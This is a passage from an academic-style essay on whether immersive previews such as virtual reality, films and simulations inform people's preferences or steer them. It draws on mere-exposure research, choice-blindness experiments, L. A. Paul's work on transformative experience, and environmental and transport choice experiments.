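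Another reply is to Rosati's claim that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so cannot address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu argues in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among those motives. The woman who criticises her friends may already wish she were kinder, which would give her reason to listen to a more empathetic version of herself. This reply works only for people who hold such an ideal.

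Sobel himself later explained, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), why philosophers keep returning to some form of informed preference. One example in the paper is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Cases like hers make it hard to treat uninformed desires as the standard. Loeb (1995) likewise describes changes of desire that look like progress, apparently because the person has learned more. A critic of immersion can hardly deny that people sometimes improve their preferences by learning more.

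Defenders also reply to Velleman that a plain description is a medium too. Hsee's work on evaluability suggests that residents will give too little weight to a road's noise if a printed sheet lists the noise in decibels and the road's cost in dollars. If no medium is neutral, an economist who distrusts films cannot simply treat print as the default.

I think this reply succeeds against anyone who treats print as safe, but it doesn't show that immersion is better, only that the two have to be compared. Velleman was criticizing a definition of "good", which needs a single answer. A council needs something less exact, and it can test how much the medium matters by giving different groups different presentations. If support for the street is 70% after the film and 66% after the printed sheet, the council can go ahead without knowing which medium was better, but if the figures are 70% and 30%,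 it can't avoid Velleman's problem.

When the samples are short, researchers can also measure Sobel's problem of sequence by reversing the order for half the participants. If the order matters, averaging the two groups gives a balanced figure for the population, but each participant's answer still depends on which option came first.

### Liking that comes from repetition

The philosophers' arguments do not show how large these influences are. The social psychologist Robert Zajonc studied one that may affect any technique that shows people an option repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), he proposed that repeated contact with something is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing, without anyone having to praise it, explain it or reward the person for looking.

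Some of Zajonc's evidence was correlational. Words with pleasant meanings tend to be more common than words with unpleasant ones, which could be because people prefer to talk about pleasant things. In his experiments, however, he controlled the exposure, showing people nonsense words and symbols between 0 and 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they judged it. The items had no meaning for them, so repetition could not have taught them that the items stood for anything good.

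The effect is modest on average. In a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, Robert Bornstein estimated the correlation between exposure and liking at about 0.26, so exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation. The effect could still matter when two options are close. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and B, and seeing A more often raises kd in the random utility model from 0 to 0.5. The chance of choosing A then rises from 50% to 62%.

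Liking doesn't keep rising, though. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking first rises with exposure and later falls. In its simplest form, such a curve is

liking = a + bn − cn²,

where n is the number of exposures, a is the starting level, and b and c are positive numbers. Liking peaks when n = b / 2c. If b were 0.2 and c were 0.005, for example, liking would peak at 20 exposures and be back at its starting level by 40.

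The number of exposures at which people begin to tire of something depends on the material and the method. Montoya and colleagues found that liking followed an inverted U, rising and then falling with repeated exposure, for visual material but not for sounds. They also found this pattern when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute. A researcher who decides how many times people will see a simulated building may therefore push their answers in either direction.

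A choice experiment might not reveal this. Repetition could make people like the whole building more without changing how much they care about its height or its cost. More people would choose the building, but the ratios between their taste parameters would stay the same, as they would if the simulation had only reduced choice error. To distinguish the two effects, economists would have to estimate a term for liking the option itself, apart from its attributes.

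*Mere Exposure*, a later review, reports that the effect has been found across cultures and species, and even when participants were not aware of having perceived anything. The review suggests that the effect may be a form of conditioning, in which people come to like a thing because nothing bad happens when it appears. If so, simulations may make dangerous options seem safer. A person who spends an hour in a simulated space colony comes to no harm because they are in a laboratory, but they may leave feeling safer about colonies in general.

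But defenders of familiarization can use the same evidence. If repetition increases liking, people's first answers may already favour their present way of life for no good reason, because they have had thousands of exposures to it and none to an unprecedented option. A period of familiarization could reduce that advantage. Experimenters can equalize exposure between two new options, but not between a new way of life and the present one.

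### Defending an answer one never gave

People can be mistaken about what they have just said they prefer. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. Many people didn't notice and explained why they preferred it. The researchers called this choice blindness.

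Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect lasts. This was in doubt because an earlier experiment with faces had found a change in preferences that was gone a week later. They recruited people on the Lund campus and analysed data from 140 of them in the first experiment. Each participant rated 12 political statements on a tablet by marking a point on a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement. One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils.

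The experimenter then went through four of the answers with the participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the line, so that someone who had opposed the school reform now appeared to support it. All participants read out each statement and their supposed position, and half also had to explain that position. Participants could correct an answer by pressing a button. A few minutes later, and again about six days later, they rated the same statements on paper, mixed with others.

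Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. A second experiment, with 232 people and a follow-up after about a week, produced almost the same split. The table shows the share of answers that had switched to the opposite side from the participant's original view.

| | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
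|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Never altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of the false answers. Participants accepted more alterations where they had been less confident, and weakly held opinions are more likely to cross the middle of the line anyway. Because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, with the unaltered ones. On a 100 mm line, the altered answers had moved about 13 mm further than the unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 5 mm further after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 12 mm and 7 mm. These shifts are smaller, but they come from a single false report that nobody repeated.

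Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the effect. Strandberg and colleagues combined both experiments and estimate that, a week later, the accepted answers had shifted by about 10 mm among people who had only acknowledged them and about 20 mm among those who had explained them. This comparison has the same weakness, since it leaves out everyone who noticed the alteration. When the researchers included the corrected answers, the extra effect of explaining was not statistically significant in either experiment.

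How long people talked about an accepted answer made no measurable difference to how far their views moved. But among those who corrected an answer, the ones who took longer moved further towards the position they had just rejected. The researchers had the impression that these people had often begun to argue for the false position before realising it wasn't theirs.

Strandberg and colleagues deny that their participants were irrational. People's recorded answers are normally good evidence of what they think. Someone who vaguely remembers opposing the school reform, but then sees a record of supporting it, may reasonably give some weight to each. Equal weights would move the person halfway to the false answer, which is about how far participants had moved after a few minutes. A false record can therefore steer people who reason well, and so could a simulation that leaves out the rent.

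### What this means for judging a technique

The Lund experiments show why stability is weak evidence for a technique. Many of the implanted opinions lasted through a week of ordinary conversations and news, although they faded. Nobody knows how many would have lasted a year. The participants were mostly students on one campus, and the statements covered only a few policy areas.

Confidence is not much better evidence. People who were more confident at the start were better at catching the alterations, but across all the altered answers, their initial confidence did not reliably predict how far their views later moved. The procedure can also produce confidence. In a 1954 study that Strandberg and colleagues cite, Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for estimates of future events, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers tended to adopt the estimates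 they had argued for, and reported more confidence than people who had not argued.

Asking participants to explain a new preference may not reveal much. Earlier analyses at Lund found no differences in meaning or emotion between the reasons people gave for altered answers and for real ones. Asking may even help make the preference last. To test this, researchers could ask only half the participants for reasons after a simulation and see whether their later answers differ from the others'.

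Telling people about the deception before their final ratings would be a stronger test, though some might by then agree with the arguments they had invented. Strandberg and colleagues explained it only after those ratings, so their experiments cannot show how many people would have returned to their first view.

These findings do not show that every change after immersion is a case of steering. The experimenters in Lund knew the altered answers were false because they had altered them, and Zajonc knew his nonsense words carried no information. A simulation of a street, by contrast, contains real information about the street along with any distortions from the headset. People's suggestibility also has limits. In the first experiment, the average unaltered answer moved by only about a millimetre in the first few minutes.

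Two residents might both turn against a new road after hearing a simulation of its traffic. One had assumed that 65 decibels was quiet. The other found the headset uncomfortable and transferred the annoyance to the road. They give the same answer with the same confidence, and both blame the noise. A researcher could tell them apart by playing a quieter road through the same headset. The first resident should become more favourable, while the second may dislike that road just as much.

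## The view that some outcomes cannot be previewed

Both residents have heard traffic before, so they can learn from a recording what more of it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's biggest choices, people have no earlier experience that a preview could build on. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you get a one-time offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and love their new lives, but they say they can't explain them to a human.

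### A missing value

Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A couple who want to decide sensibly will imagine life with a child and life without one, then choose whichever seems better. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) compares this with the procedure in decision theory. For each option, a person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. To do this, the person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.

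The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks a couple deciding whether to have a child cannot preview what parenthood will be like for them. She compares them with Mary, Frank Jackson's fictional character who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can read all about colour, but she will learn what red looks like only when she sees it. Until then, she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. She argues that having a child of one's own is also epistemically transformative, and that babysitting is too different to show what it is like. Parenthood is often personally transformative too, which means it changes what people care about. A new parent may care less about work, for example.

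Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities of outcomes, but these rules still require knowing how good or bad the outcomes would be. The maximin rule, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul gives the example of a visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, a spread that some people love and others find disgusting. The visitor can list both reactions as possible outcomes without knowing how good or bad either would be. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019), she describes this missing information as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

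She grants that a couple might guess the value correctly, but says they would have no basis for the guess. She also accepts that they could choose for other reasons, such as wanting an heir.

### An accurate preview can still miss the outcome

This criticism differs from the charge of steering because it applies even when everything in the simulation is accurate. Paul mentions programmes that give teenagers a doll that needs constant attention and wakes them three times a night, to convince them that they aren't ready for children. Even if the doll cried exactly as often as a real baby, a teenager who looked after it would learn something true about broken sleep, but nothing about loving a child of her own. Designers don't know how to make a doll evoke a parent's love, whereas they could easily add the rent to a simulation of a flat that left it out.

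Several of the usual tests would miss this gap. The teenager could give the same answer after a film, a leaflet and the doll, and repeat it for months, because all three leave out the same thing.

### Treating one's own reaction as uncertain

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks decision theory can deal with the missing value. People already make choices without knowing whether it will rain or whether an application will succeed. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew proposes that they treat their future utilities, the values they would place on outcomes, as further unknown facts about the world. For example, a person considering parenthood would list the values it might have for them and give each a probability.

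He works through an invented case in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (2017). Among existing parents, 10% value being a parent at 10 units, 60% at 3 units and 30% at −12. Someone who has no reason to think they differ from these parents can use the percentages as probabilities. If they are sure that they can adopt, the expected value of doing so is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

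If remaining childless is worth 0, they should not adopt, even though 70% of parents are glad of the experience. The calculation requires them to know only how much they might value parenthood, not what it is like. Paul comes close to granting this when she says that a perfect physical duplicate of you who had become a parent could tell you which values to assign. She dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, but ordinary parents may be imperfect substitutes.

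Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reactions is not authentic. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because the statistics favour childlessness. Pettigrew replies that he would consult a survey of parents to learn about himself, and would stop relying on the survey if he found that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in everything else. Sally can also count her long-standing wish as evidence. Villiger (2024), in an overview also called *Transformative Experience*, describes his own similar proposal to combine other people's reports with reflection on one's past and present desires.

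Other critics doubt that the feel of an outcome matters so much. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book, points out that one would expect a person to be able to refuse vampirehood rationally, for example because they object to drinking blood, whatever it feels like. Paul answers that the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs every other consideration. She proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like, however it turns out. But Villiger reports that critics have used her answer against this proposal, because a terrible experience could also outweigh the value of discovery.

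### What a preview is worth

Once people treat their reactions as uncertain, they can calculate what a preview would be worth. Suppose someone thinks a new way of life has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to them and a 0.4 chance of being worth −5. Staying put is worth 3. If they have to decide without a preview, the expected value of going ahead is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

This is more than 3, so they should go ahead, despite a 40% chance of regretting it. With a perfectly accurate preview, they would go ahead only if the new life was worth 10 and would otherwise keep the 3 they already have:

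0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.

The preview is therefore worth 7.2 − 4 = 3.2. All of the gain comes from the 0.4 chance that it prevents a mistake that would have lost them 8.

A less accurate preview is worth less. If it is right 80% of the time, both when the new life would be good for them and when it would be bad, the expected value is 5.72 and the preview is worth 1.72. If it is right less than about 57% of the time, they would do better to ignore it and go ahead.

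These sums assume that the preview reveals people's values without changing them. Imagine that 100 people in this position try it. Sixty would have valued the new life at 10 and forty at −5, but the preview itself changes twenty of the forty, who now value it at 10 as well. Eighty people go ahead and twenty stay. Judged by the values they hold afterwards, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6,

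which makes the preview worth 4.6. That can't all be information, because even perfect information was worth only 3.2. Judged by the values they held before, the twenty converts have chosen something worth −5, and the average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6,

which makes the preview worth 1.6.

Pettigrew's first paper handles values that change over time with a weighted sum of a person's earlier and later values. If the later values get weight w and the earlier ones 1 − w, the preview is worth 1.6 + 3w. He admits that the formula only makes the problem precise, because somebody still has to choose w. If w is low, a person who now prefers friends to family may reject parenthood merely because they aren't yet a parent, and if w is high, a left-wing voter may have to defer to the right-wing person they expect to become.

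A preview can also change how people feel about the life they already have. If it shows the new life accurately but makes the current one seem dull, so that the current life's value falls from 3 to 1, the expected value is 6.4 and the preview is worth only 2.4. Villiger argues that even imagining an outcome influences the later experience, and that optimistic expectations tend to improve that experience.

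### Building an experience from its parts

The philosopher Amy Kind disputes Paul's claim that people can't imagine these outcomes in advance. In *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), she describes "imaginative scaffolding", in which people start from past experiences and add, remove or alter parts. A hiker who knows other desert trails can imagine a new one. Someone who has loved a parent, a friend and a dog may be able to build on those experiences to imagine loving a child.

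Imagining an unfamiliar experience accurately takes related experience and practice. Kind's son needed hundreds or perhaps thousands of attempts to learn a trick serve at table tennis, and he still succeeds only about one time in three. By contrast, she suspects that most future parents spend a few minutes imagining parental love and then give up. They would do better to break the experience into smaller parts and work on each. They also have to imagine within the facts, which is a different skill from inventing fantasies. Her model is Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who tested cattle-handling equipment in her head, with different breeds and in different weather, before anyone built it. In a later article, *Learning to Imagine* (2022), Kind discusses how people might train this ability.

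Grandin, however, could see how cattle behaved in the finished equipment and correct her next design. Someone imagining an unprecedented option gets no such feedback. Kind mentions people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine parental love and said afterwards that they had imagined it roughly right. But there were few of them, and they were judging their success from memory.

Mathony and Messerli (2022) sorted 84 studies of affective forecasting, in which people predict their own feelings, according to whether the experience was transformative. People's predictions were no worse for transformative experiences than for others, which counts against Paul's view that such experiences are special. The results still give little support for relying on imagination, because people overestimated how much both kinds of experience would affect their happiness.

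Kind accepts that scaffolding may fail when an experience has no familiar parts. Mary may be unable to imagine red from her experience of black and white, and a person may be unable to imagine having a new magnetic sense. Many unprecedented options have some familiar parts. Would-be settlers on Mars could draw on months spent in a submarine or an Antarctic station, but they would have no experience comparable to knowing that they will never return.

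### Asking someone who has been there

Instead of imagining an outcome, people can sometimes ask how someone else reacted to it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. In their first experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw the man's profile and photograph and had to imagine the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The researchers then compared each woman's prediction with how much she enjoyed the date. Time magazine reports that 33 women took part, while the paper's abstract gives 25 for the analysis; the other eight presumably supplied the first enjoyment reports.

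The women who had only a stranger's report made more accurate predictions. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, and again a report of someone else's reaction helped more than information about the evaluation itself. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement in accuracy at 30 to 60 percent. But both the participants and independent judges expected the information about the event to be more useful. People offered a choice between a detailed simulation and a stranger's report may therefore choose the simulation, even when the report would help them more.

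These were small experiments about brief events, with students who had much in common. Reports are harder to use when an outcome lasts for years. Paul reviews research on parents and finds that, on many measures, those with children at home have lower life satisfaction on average. People who never had children are about as satisfied as those whose children have left home. However, one study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Parents also cannot say how satisfied they would have been without children.

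In the vampire case, you also have to decide how much weight to give the values you would have after the change. Your friends' enthusiasm may accurately predict your own, but it reflects the preferences they now have as vampires.

No reports exist for an unprecedented option. The arithmetic in Pettigrew's method still works, but no survey can supply the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and small errors in them can reverse the decision. If the chance of the good outcome is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the new life has an expected value of 2.5 and the person should keep their current one.

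### Reversible choices and the cost of waiting

Some people conclude that we should prefer reversible options and postpone irreversible ones. In the example above, suppose a person can try the new life and return to the old one with a loss of 2. They have a 0.6 chance of staying at 10 and a 0.4 chance of coming back to 1, so the expected value is 6.4, compared with 4 for an irreversible move. This assumes that the trial gives them an accurate idea of the full outcome and that they still judge it by their old values. Paul's vampires say they would never go back even if they could, but that might be because the life is wonderful or because it has changed them.

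Postponing a decision can amount to making one. Paul says that a person who relied on the inconclusive evidence about parents might have to put off deciding, and that in some contexts this is the same as remaining childless. The vampire offer is made only once, so putting off that decision means declining.

How much a person risks by waiting depends on how good their present life is. Suppose a reliable report will eventually arrive, and the only danger is that the offer will lapse first. If staying put is worth 3, waiting is better than going ahead immediately when the offer has more than about a 24% chance of remaining open. If staying put is worth 0, as it might be for someone with a painful illness, the chance must be more than 67%. Both figures leave out what the person loses while waiting.

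Some philosophers think humanity should reflect for a very long time before making irreversible choices. That might improve people's reasons, but nobody could report from experience what the outcome is like. For example, if a hundred people each wait for someone else to try a new life first, none of them will find out whether it is worth 10 or −5.

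## Does virtual reality reduce error or change the answer?

Researchers can simulate an outcome when they cannot wait for somebody to live through it. Virtual reality is the most elaborate way to do this, and economists have tested it mainly in choice experiments about visible changes, such as a flooded marsh or new street trees. They hope that people will choose more consistently when they can see an option. If a simulation only made choices more consistent, the ratios between people's taste parameters would stay the same, but at least some of these ratios changed in most of the experiments.

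Economists first used "virtual reality" for computer-generated films and models on an ordinary screen, but the term now usually means a headset that blocks out the room and lets the wearer look around. This matters in practice because anyone with a web browser can watch a film, but people generally have to visit a laboratory to use a headset.

### A Norfolk marsh in hectares and from the air

*Reducing gain–loss asymmetry* (Bateman, Day and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the first such experiments. It concerned the coast at Holme in Norfolk, England, where sea defences determine how much land is freshwater nature reserve, farmland or tidal mudflat. The researchers built a virtual model of 274 hectares from maps and height data for the site. They then asked 288 students to make 16 choices each between the present layout and an alternative that came with a higher water bill. The reserve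 covered 93 hectares at the time, and the alternatives ranged from no reserve to 149 hectares.

All the students first saw a paper map and photographs of the area. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One group read the areas in hectares, another watched a fly-through of each option on a desktop computer, and the third received both. The second and third groups saw the same flight paths, and all three groups read the cost as a number.

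| | Numbers | Fly-through | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1.94 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Value of a hectare of reserve lost | £0.93 | £0.49 | £0.53 |
| Value of a hectare of reserve gained | £0.22 | £0.15 | £0.14 |
| Gap between losses and gains | £0.71 | £0.35 | £0.39 |
| Losses divided by gains | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Error variance, a measure of choice error, was a quarter lower with the fly-through than with numbers alone, and 38% lower with the two together. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

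Bateman and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the values of losses and gains roughly halved. People commonly put a higher value on a loss than on a gain of the same size, and economists regard a large gap as a sign that survey answers are unreliable. But the ratio in the bottom row fell much less than the gap, because the students who saw the fly-through gave lower values for gains as well as losses. If both values had fallen by 35%, as the value of gains did, the gap would have shrunk from 71 pence to 46. About two-thirds of the reduction can therefore be explained without any change in how people weigh losses against gains.

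Even that calculation is uncertain, because the experiment measured gains imprecisely. In the fly-through group, the value of a hectare gained has a standard error of about 10 pence, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 33 pence, and the ratio could be almost anything above 1.5. The estimates for losses are much more precise, and the fall from 93 pence to 49 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

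The researchers' explanation is that people struggle to judge an area in hectares, so they cautiously put a high value on losing it. A loss that sounds large on paper may look modest from the air. The aerial view could be correcting people's judgment, but it also makes most things look small. If students had travelled through the marsh at head height, they might have thought the same loss was enormous, and nobody varied the altitude to find out.

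The students who had both formats knew how many hectares were at stake, yet they gave almost the same values as those who saw only the fly-through. So the images largely determined their valuations. The images may have helped them understand the hectares properly for the first time, or may have distracted them from the figures. The difference matters for policy because, if the reserve shrank by 50 hectares, students who read only the numbers would value the loss at about £47 a year each, and those who saw only the fly-through at about £25.

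### Why an estimate of error depends on tastes

When taste ratios change, it is also harder to tell whether error fell. With choice data, economists can estimate only the product of each taste parameter and k, a number that rises as choice error falls. To compare two groups, they have to assume that at least one taste is the same in both.

In an invented example, readers' choices yield products of 0.02 for a hectare of reserve and −0.02 for a pound on the bill, while viewers' choices yield 0.015 and −0.03. Dividing the first number by the size of the second gives the value of a hectare, which is £1 for readers and 50 pence for viewers. These values don't depend on k, because it cancels out in the division.

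An economist who assumes that both groups care equally about money will conclude that the simulation reduced error, with k 50% higher among the viewers, and that the viewers care half as much about the reserve. One who assumes that both groups care equally about the reserve will conclude from the same data that the simulation increased error, with k 25% lower among the viewers, and that the viewers care twice as much about money.

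If only k had changed, both products would have moved by the same percentage and the two economists would have agreed. The claim that a simulation reduced error is therefore weakest in the experiments where the simulation also changed people's relative tastes. Bateman and colleagues assumed in their main model that all three groups gave the same weight to cost and to flooded land. If the fly-through made students more careful with money, part of that change would appear in the model as a fall in error.

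### Seawalls in New Zealand

Researchers can detect some mistakes without any such assumption. In *Using virtual environments to improve the realism of choice experiments*, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2016) looked for one such mistake in an online survey of 1,062 New Zealanders who had visited the Coromandel Peninsula in the past year. Erosion there threatens houses close to the beach. A council can do nothing, build a seawall, or remove the front row of houses and restore the dunes. It can also allow or forbid building on the headland.

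Each person ranked six options for each of three invented beaches. Everyone had a written description and a small image of each option. About half, chosen at random, could also play a 30-second tour, which began with a view from above and then moved along the beach at the height of someone walking.

The researchers shuffled the options that involved a change, so an option's position on the screen carried no information about it. People in both groups still favoured options further to the left, but those who saw the videos did so less. Because favouring an option for its position is a mistake under any theory of preferences, this is some of the clearest evidence that a simulation can improve people's choices.

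The researchers also estimated that k was 31% larger in the video group. That is a modest improvement. Someone who would otherwise pick the better of two options 62% of the time would pick it about 66% of the time.

It isn't clear that seeing the beaches produced the improvement. About a fifth of the video group never pressed the button, and nobody watched more than six of the 18 videos. For most of the options they ranked, people in this group had only the same text and image as everyone else. In a pilot, the video group enjoyed the survey more, and in the main survey 97% of the video group finished, compared with 93% of the others. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may have reduced error by keeping people interested. A control group shown entertaining videos of some other coast would help to settle this.

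The videos also seem to have changed what people wanted. Average willingness to pay for a 200-metre seawall was $47 a year without the videos and −$3 with them, and the results were similar for walls up to 800 metres long. For the longest restored dune, the video group would pay more, $134 compared with $107. The groups did not differ significantly over building on the headland. The statistical evidence about the seawalls is mixed. A test on simulated values found a clear difference, but when the researchers analysed both groups together, none of the differences in particular tastes was significant on its own.

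Someone who reads the word "seawall" may think mainly of the houses it protects. A video also shows the concrete that would replace the sand, which is relevant information. But the designers had to choose how the concrete looked, and they copied the texture of a nearby wall. A more attractive wall might have produced a higher figure.

The researchers ask whether the videos changed people's preferences instead of making the measurement more accurate. They reply that a fair representation of the landscape should lead people to make fewer wrong assumptions. That is reasonable for seawalls, since anyone can compare the virtual wall with a real one.

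### Street trees through a headset

*Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents' certainty in discrete choice experiments?* (Mokas, Lizin and colleagues, 2021) compared text, video and a virtual reality headset in Belgium. The 180 participants, 60 for each format, each made 12 choices about greenery in an imaginary Flemish street. Those with the headset could look around and move along the street, while those with the video watched an 18-second clip. The table shows the average each group would pay, in euros a month, compared with a street with a few low-canopy trees and a few planters on one side.

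| Change to the street | Text | Video | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many high-canopy trees | 3.70 | 6.55 | 9.90 |
| Few high-canopy trees | 2.64 | 7.07 | 7.39 |
| Many low-canopy trees | 10.69 | 6.51 | 5.57 |
| Many planters | 1.38 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| Greenery on both sides | 12.70 | 11.45 | 15.87 |

People who read the text valued many low-canopy trees almost three times as highly as many high-canopy ones. People who used the headset valued the high-canopy trees nearly twice as highly as the low-canopy ones. Lower choice error cannot explain this reversal, because k cancels out of willingness to pay.

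The researchers also asked people how certain they were of each choice, on a scale from 1 to 10. The headset group averaged 0.35 points higher than the text group, a small but statistically significant difference. The video group was in between and did not differ significantly from either. As with choice blindness, though, greater certainty does not show that the headset group was right about the trees.

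The evidence on choice error is weaker than it first appears. Mokas and colleagues estimate that k was 1.01 times as large with video as with text, and 1.32 times as large with the headset, and they call both results statistically significant. However, their published test statistics appear to compare these ratios with zero rather than with one, and a ratio of one would mean no difference. If so, the standard errors are about 0.16 and 0.25, and neither ratio is clearly above one. Mokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate error from tastes when they compare the three groups' models.

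The trees may have changed places because the text group didn't know what they were being offered. Most people probably have no clear picture of a "high-canopy" tree, whereas the headset group could see the shade and the shape of the branches. But Mokas and colleagues also concede that people may have responded to how attractive the designers had made each kind of tree. The video and headset groups agreed on most of the values, which suggests that the headset added little to the video. Their agreement isn't evidence that the trees were realistic, because both groups saw the same digital trees.

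Earlier experiments suggest that such details can affect answers. Mokas and colleagues cite a 2008 survey by Labao and others in which people would pay more after seeing colour photographs than after seeing black-and-white ones. Colour can give people information about a landscape. But Mokas and colleagues also cite work on urban design by Hurtubia and others (2015) in which the colour temperature of the images influenced people's choices, even though a warmer tint gives no information about a proposed street.

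Images also don't always reduce error. Mokas and colleagues review an experiment by Shr and others (2019) in which people's answers became more random when they had images. In another experiment they review, by Rid and others (2018), people understood housing options better from computer-generated still images than from video. Pictures contain many details unrelated to the attributes under study, and some people may base their choices on those.

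The headset may also have weakened people's preference for the status quo. Those who wore it were more willing than the text group to choose some change to the street over no change. This matters if status quo bias helps explain why people refuse unfamiliar options. But the excitement of using the headset could equally explain the result, and neither the Norfolk nor the New Zealand experiment found a significant effect of this kind.

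### Driverless taxis, online and then in a headset

Marshes, beaches and trees are familiar to nearly everyone, but in *A stated choice experiment to estimate preference for fully automated taxis*, Yin and Cherchi studied an option that their respondents were unlikely to have used. In a 2022 online survey, 156 residents of north-east England chose between an ordinary taxi and one with no driver or steering wheel. About a week later, they made the same kinds of choices in a headset. They stood at a virtual taxi rank in Newcastle, where they could see both kinds of taxi collecting passengers, and picked one at a ticket board.

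Building the simulation exposed odd conventions in ordinary surveys. The researchers had planned to include payment method as a feature of each taxi, but this seemed absurd at the virtual rank, since at a ticket machine you select how to pay only after you have made your choice. Imagining the same journey over and over also felt strange, so they let people pick a new destination each time. Building a simulation can therefore improve the questions even if researchers then ask them on paper.

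Choice error did not differ significantly between the two surveys, but some preferences did. In the headset, people would pay £18.00 to save an hour of waiting, compared with £14.60 online, and £1.20 for a taxi with good reviews, compared with £0.72. Yin and Cherchi suggest that people took waiting more seriously when they could see the queue and where they would have to stand. They give no margins of error for these sums. The estimated weights on cost, travel time, waiting time, fuel and reviews were all larger in the headset, by between 18% and 96%. Some of that increase could reflect more consistent choices, even though the overall test did not detect a difference in error.

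The order of the surveys is a bigger problem. Everyone answered online first, so by the time they put on the headset they had already practised the task and had a week to think about driverless taxis. Either could have changed their answers even without the simulation, and Yin and Cherchi accept that the order may have had an effect. Asking half the participants to start with the headset would have shown how much the order mattered. Another group could have taken the online survey twice, to show how much answers change with a week's delay alone.

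Attitudes also seemed to affect choices differently online and in the headset. Online, people who trusted automation more were much more likely to choose the driverless taxi. In the headset, the weight on trust fell from 1.40 to 0.34 and was no longer statistically significant, while the weight on perceived safety doubled, from 0.40 to 0.81, and became significant. Yin and Cherchi argue that trust matters less once people have watched the taxis operating. If so, the result is worrying. A programmer decides whether a virtual taxi crashes, so its driving is no evidence of how a real one drives, and people who stop worrying about trust after watching it have been steered, however realistic the street looks.

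### The Amazon on a tablet and in a warm room

The Belgian results suggest that video may have most of the effect of a headset. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) tested this with a much richer simulation. The experiment took place at the London School of Economics, and the final analysis covers 246 people, mostly students. Some spent nine minutes in a headset, watching wildlife, river journeys and logging in the Amazon rainforest. The room was 32°C, with 70% humidity and the scent of rain on soil. The others watched a recording of the same material on a tablet, with no added heat or scent.

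Everyone then said how much they would donate to a programme protecting 20% of the forest and to another protecting 50%. People in such surveys often offer nearly the same amount however much they would get, as they did for the polluted lakes in Ontario. Chung measured their response as an elasticity:

elasticity = (change in payment ÷ average payment) ÷ (change in area ÷ average area).

In the video group, the model predicts payments £4.15 higher for the larger programme, and the average payment was £8.40. The change in area was 30 percentage points, and the average area was 35%. The elasticity is therefore (4.15 ÷ 8.40) ÷ (30 ÷ 35) = 0.576, so protecting 10% more forest raised payments by roughly 6%. In the headset group, the elasticity was 0.588.

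These figures are almost identical, but the experiment does not show that the formats are equivalent. The headset's estimated extra effect was £0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from −£1.65 to £3.38. The effect of area in the video group was only £4.15, so a headset could still make a considerable difference in either direction.

Chung's experiment also had no text-only group, so it cannot show that either format improved on a written description. Each person valued both programmes, which by itself makes people respond more to quantity, as it did in Frederick and Fischhoff's study of household goods. People who only read a description and answered the same two questions might therefore have responded to quantity nearly as much as the viewers did.

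The experiment did involve real money, which is rare in this literature. Half the participants made donations that could become binding, while the others only said what they would give. In the video group, hypothetical donations were 4.6 times as large as real ones for the smaller programme and 4.9 times as large for the larger. In the headset group, they were 5.2 and 5.3 times as large. The difference between the formats may be chance, but there is no sign that the headset brought people's answers closer to what they would actually pay, even though its wearers felt more strongly that they were in the rainforest (an average rating of 5.3, compared with 3.8 for video).

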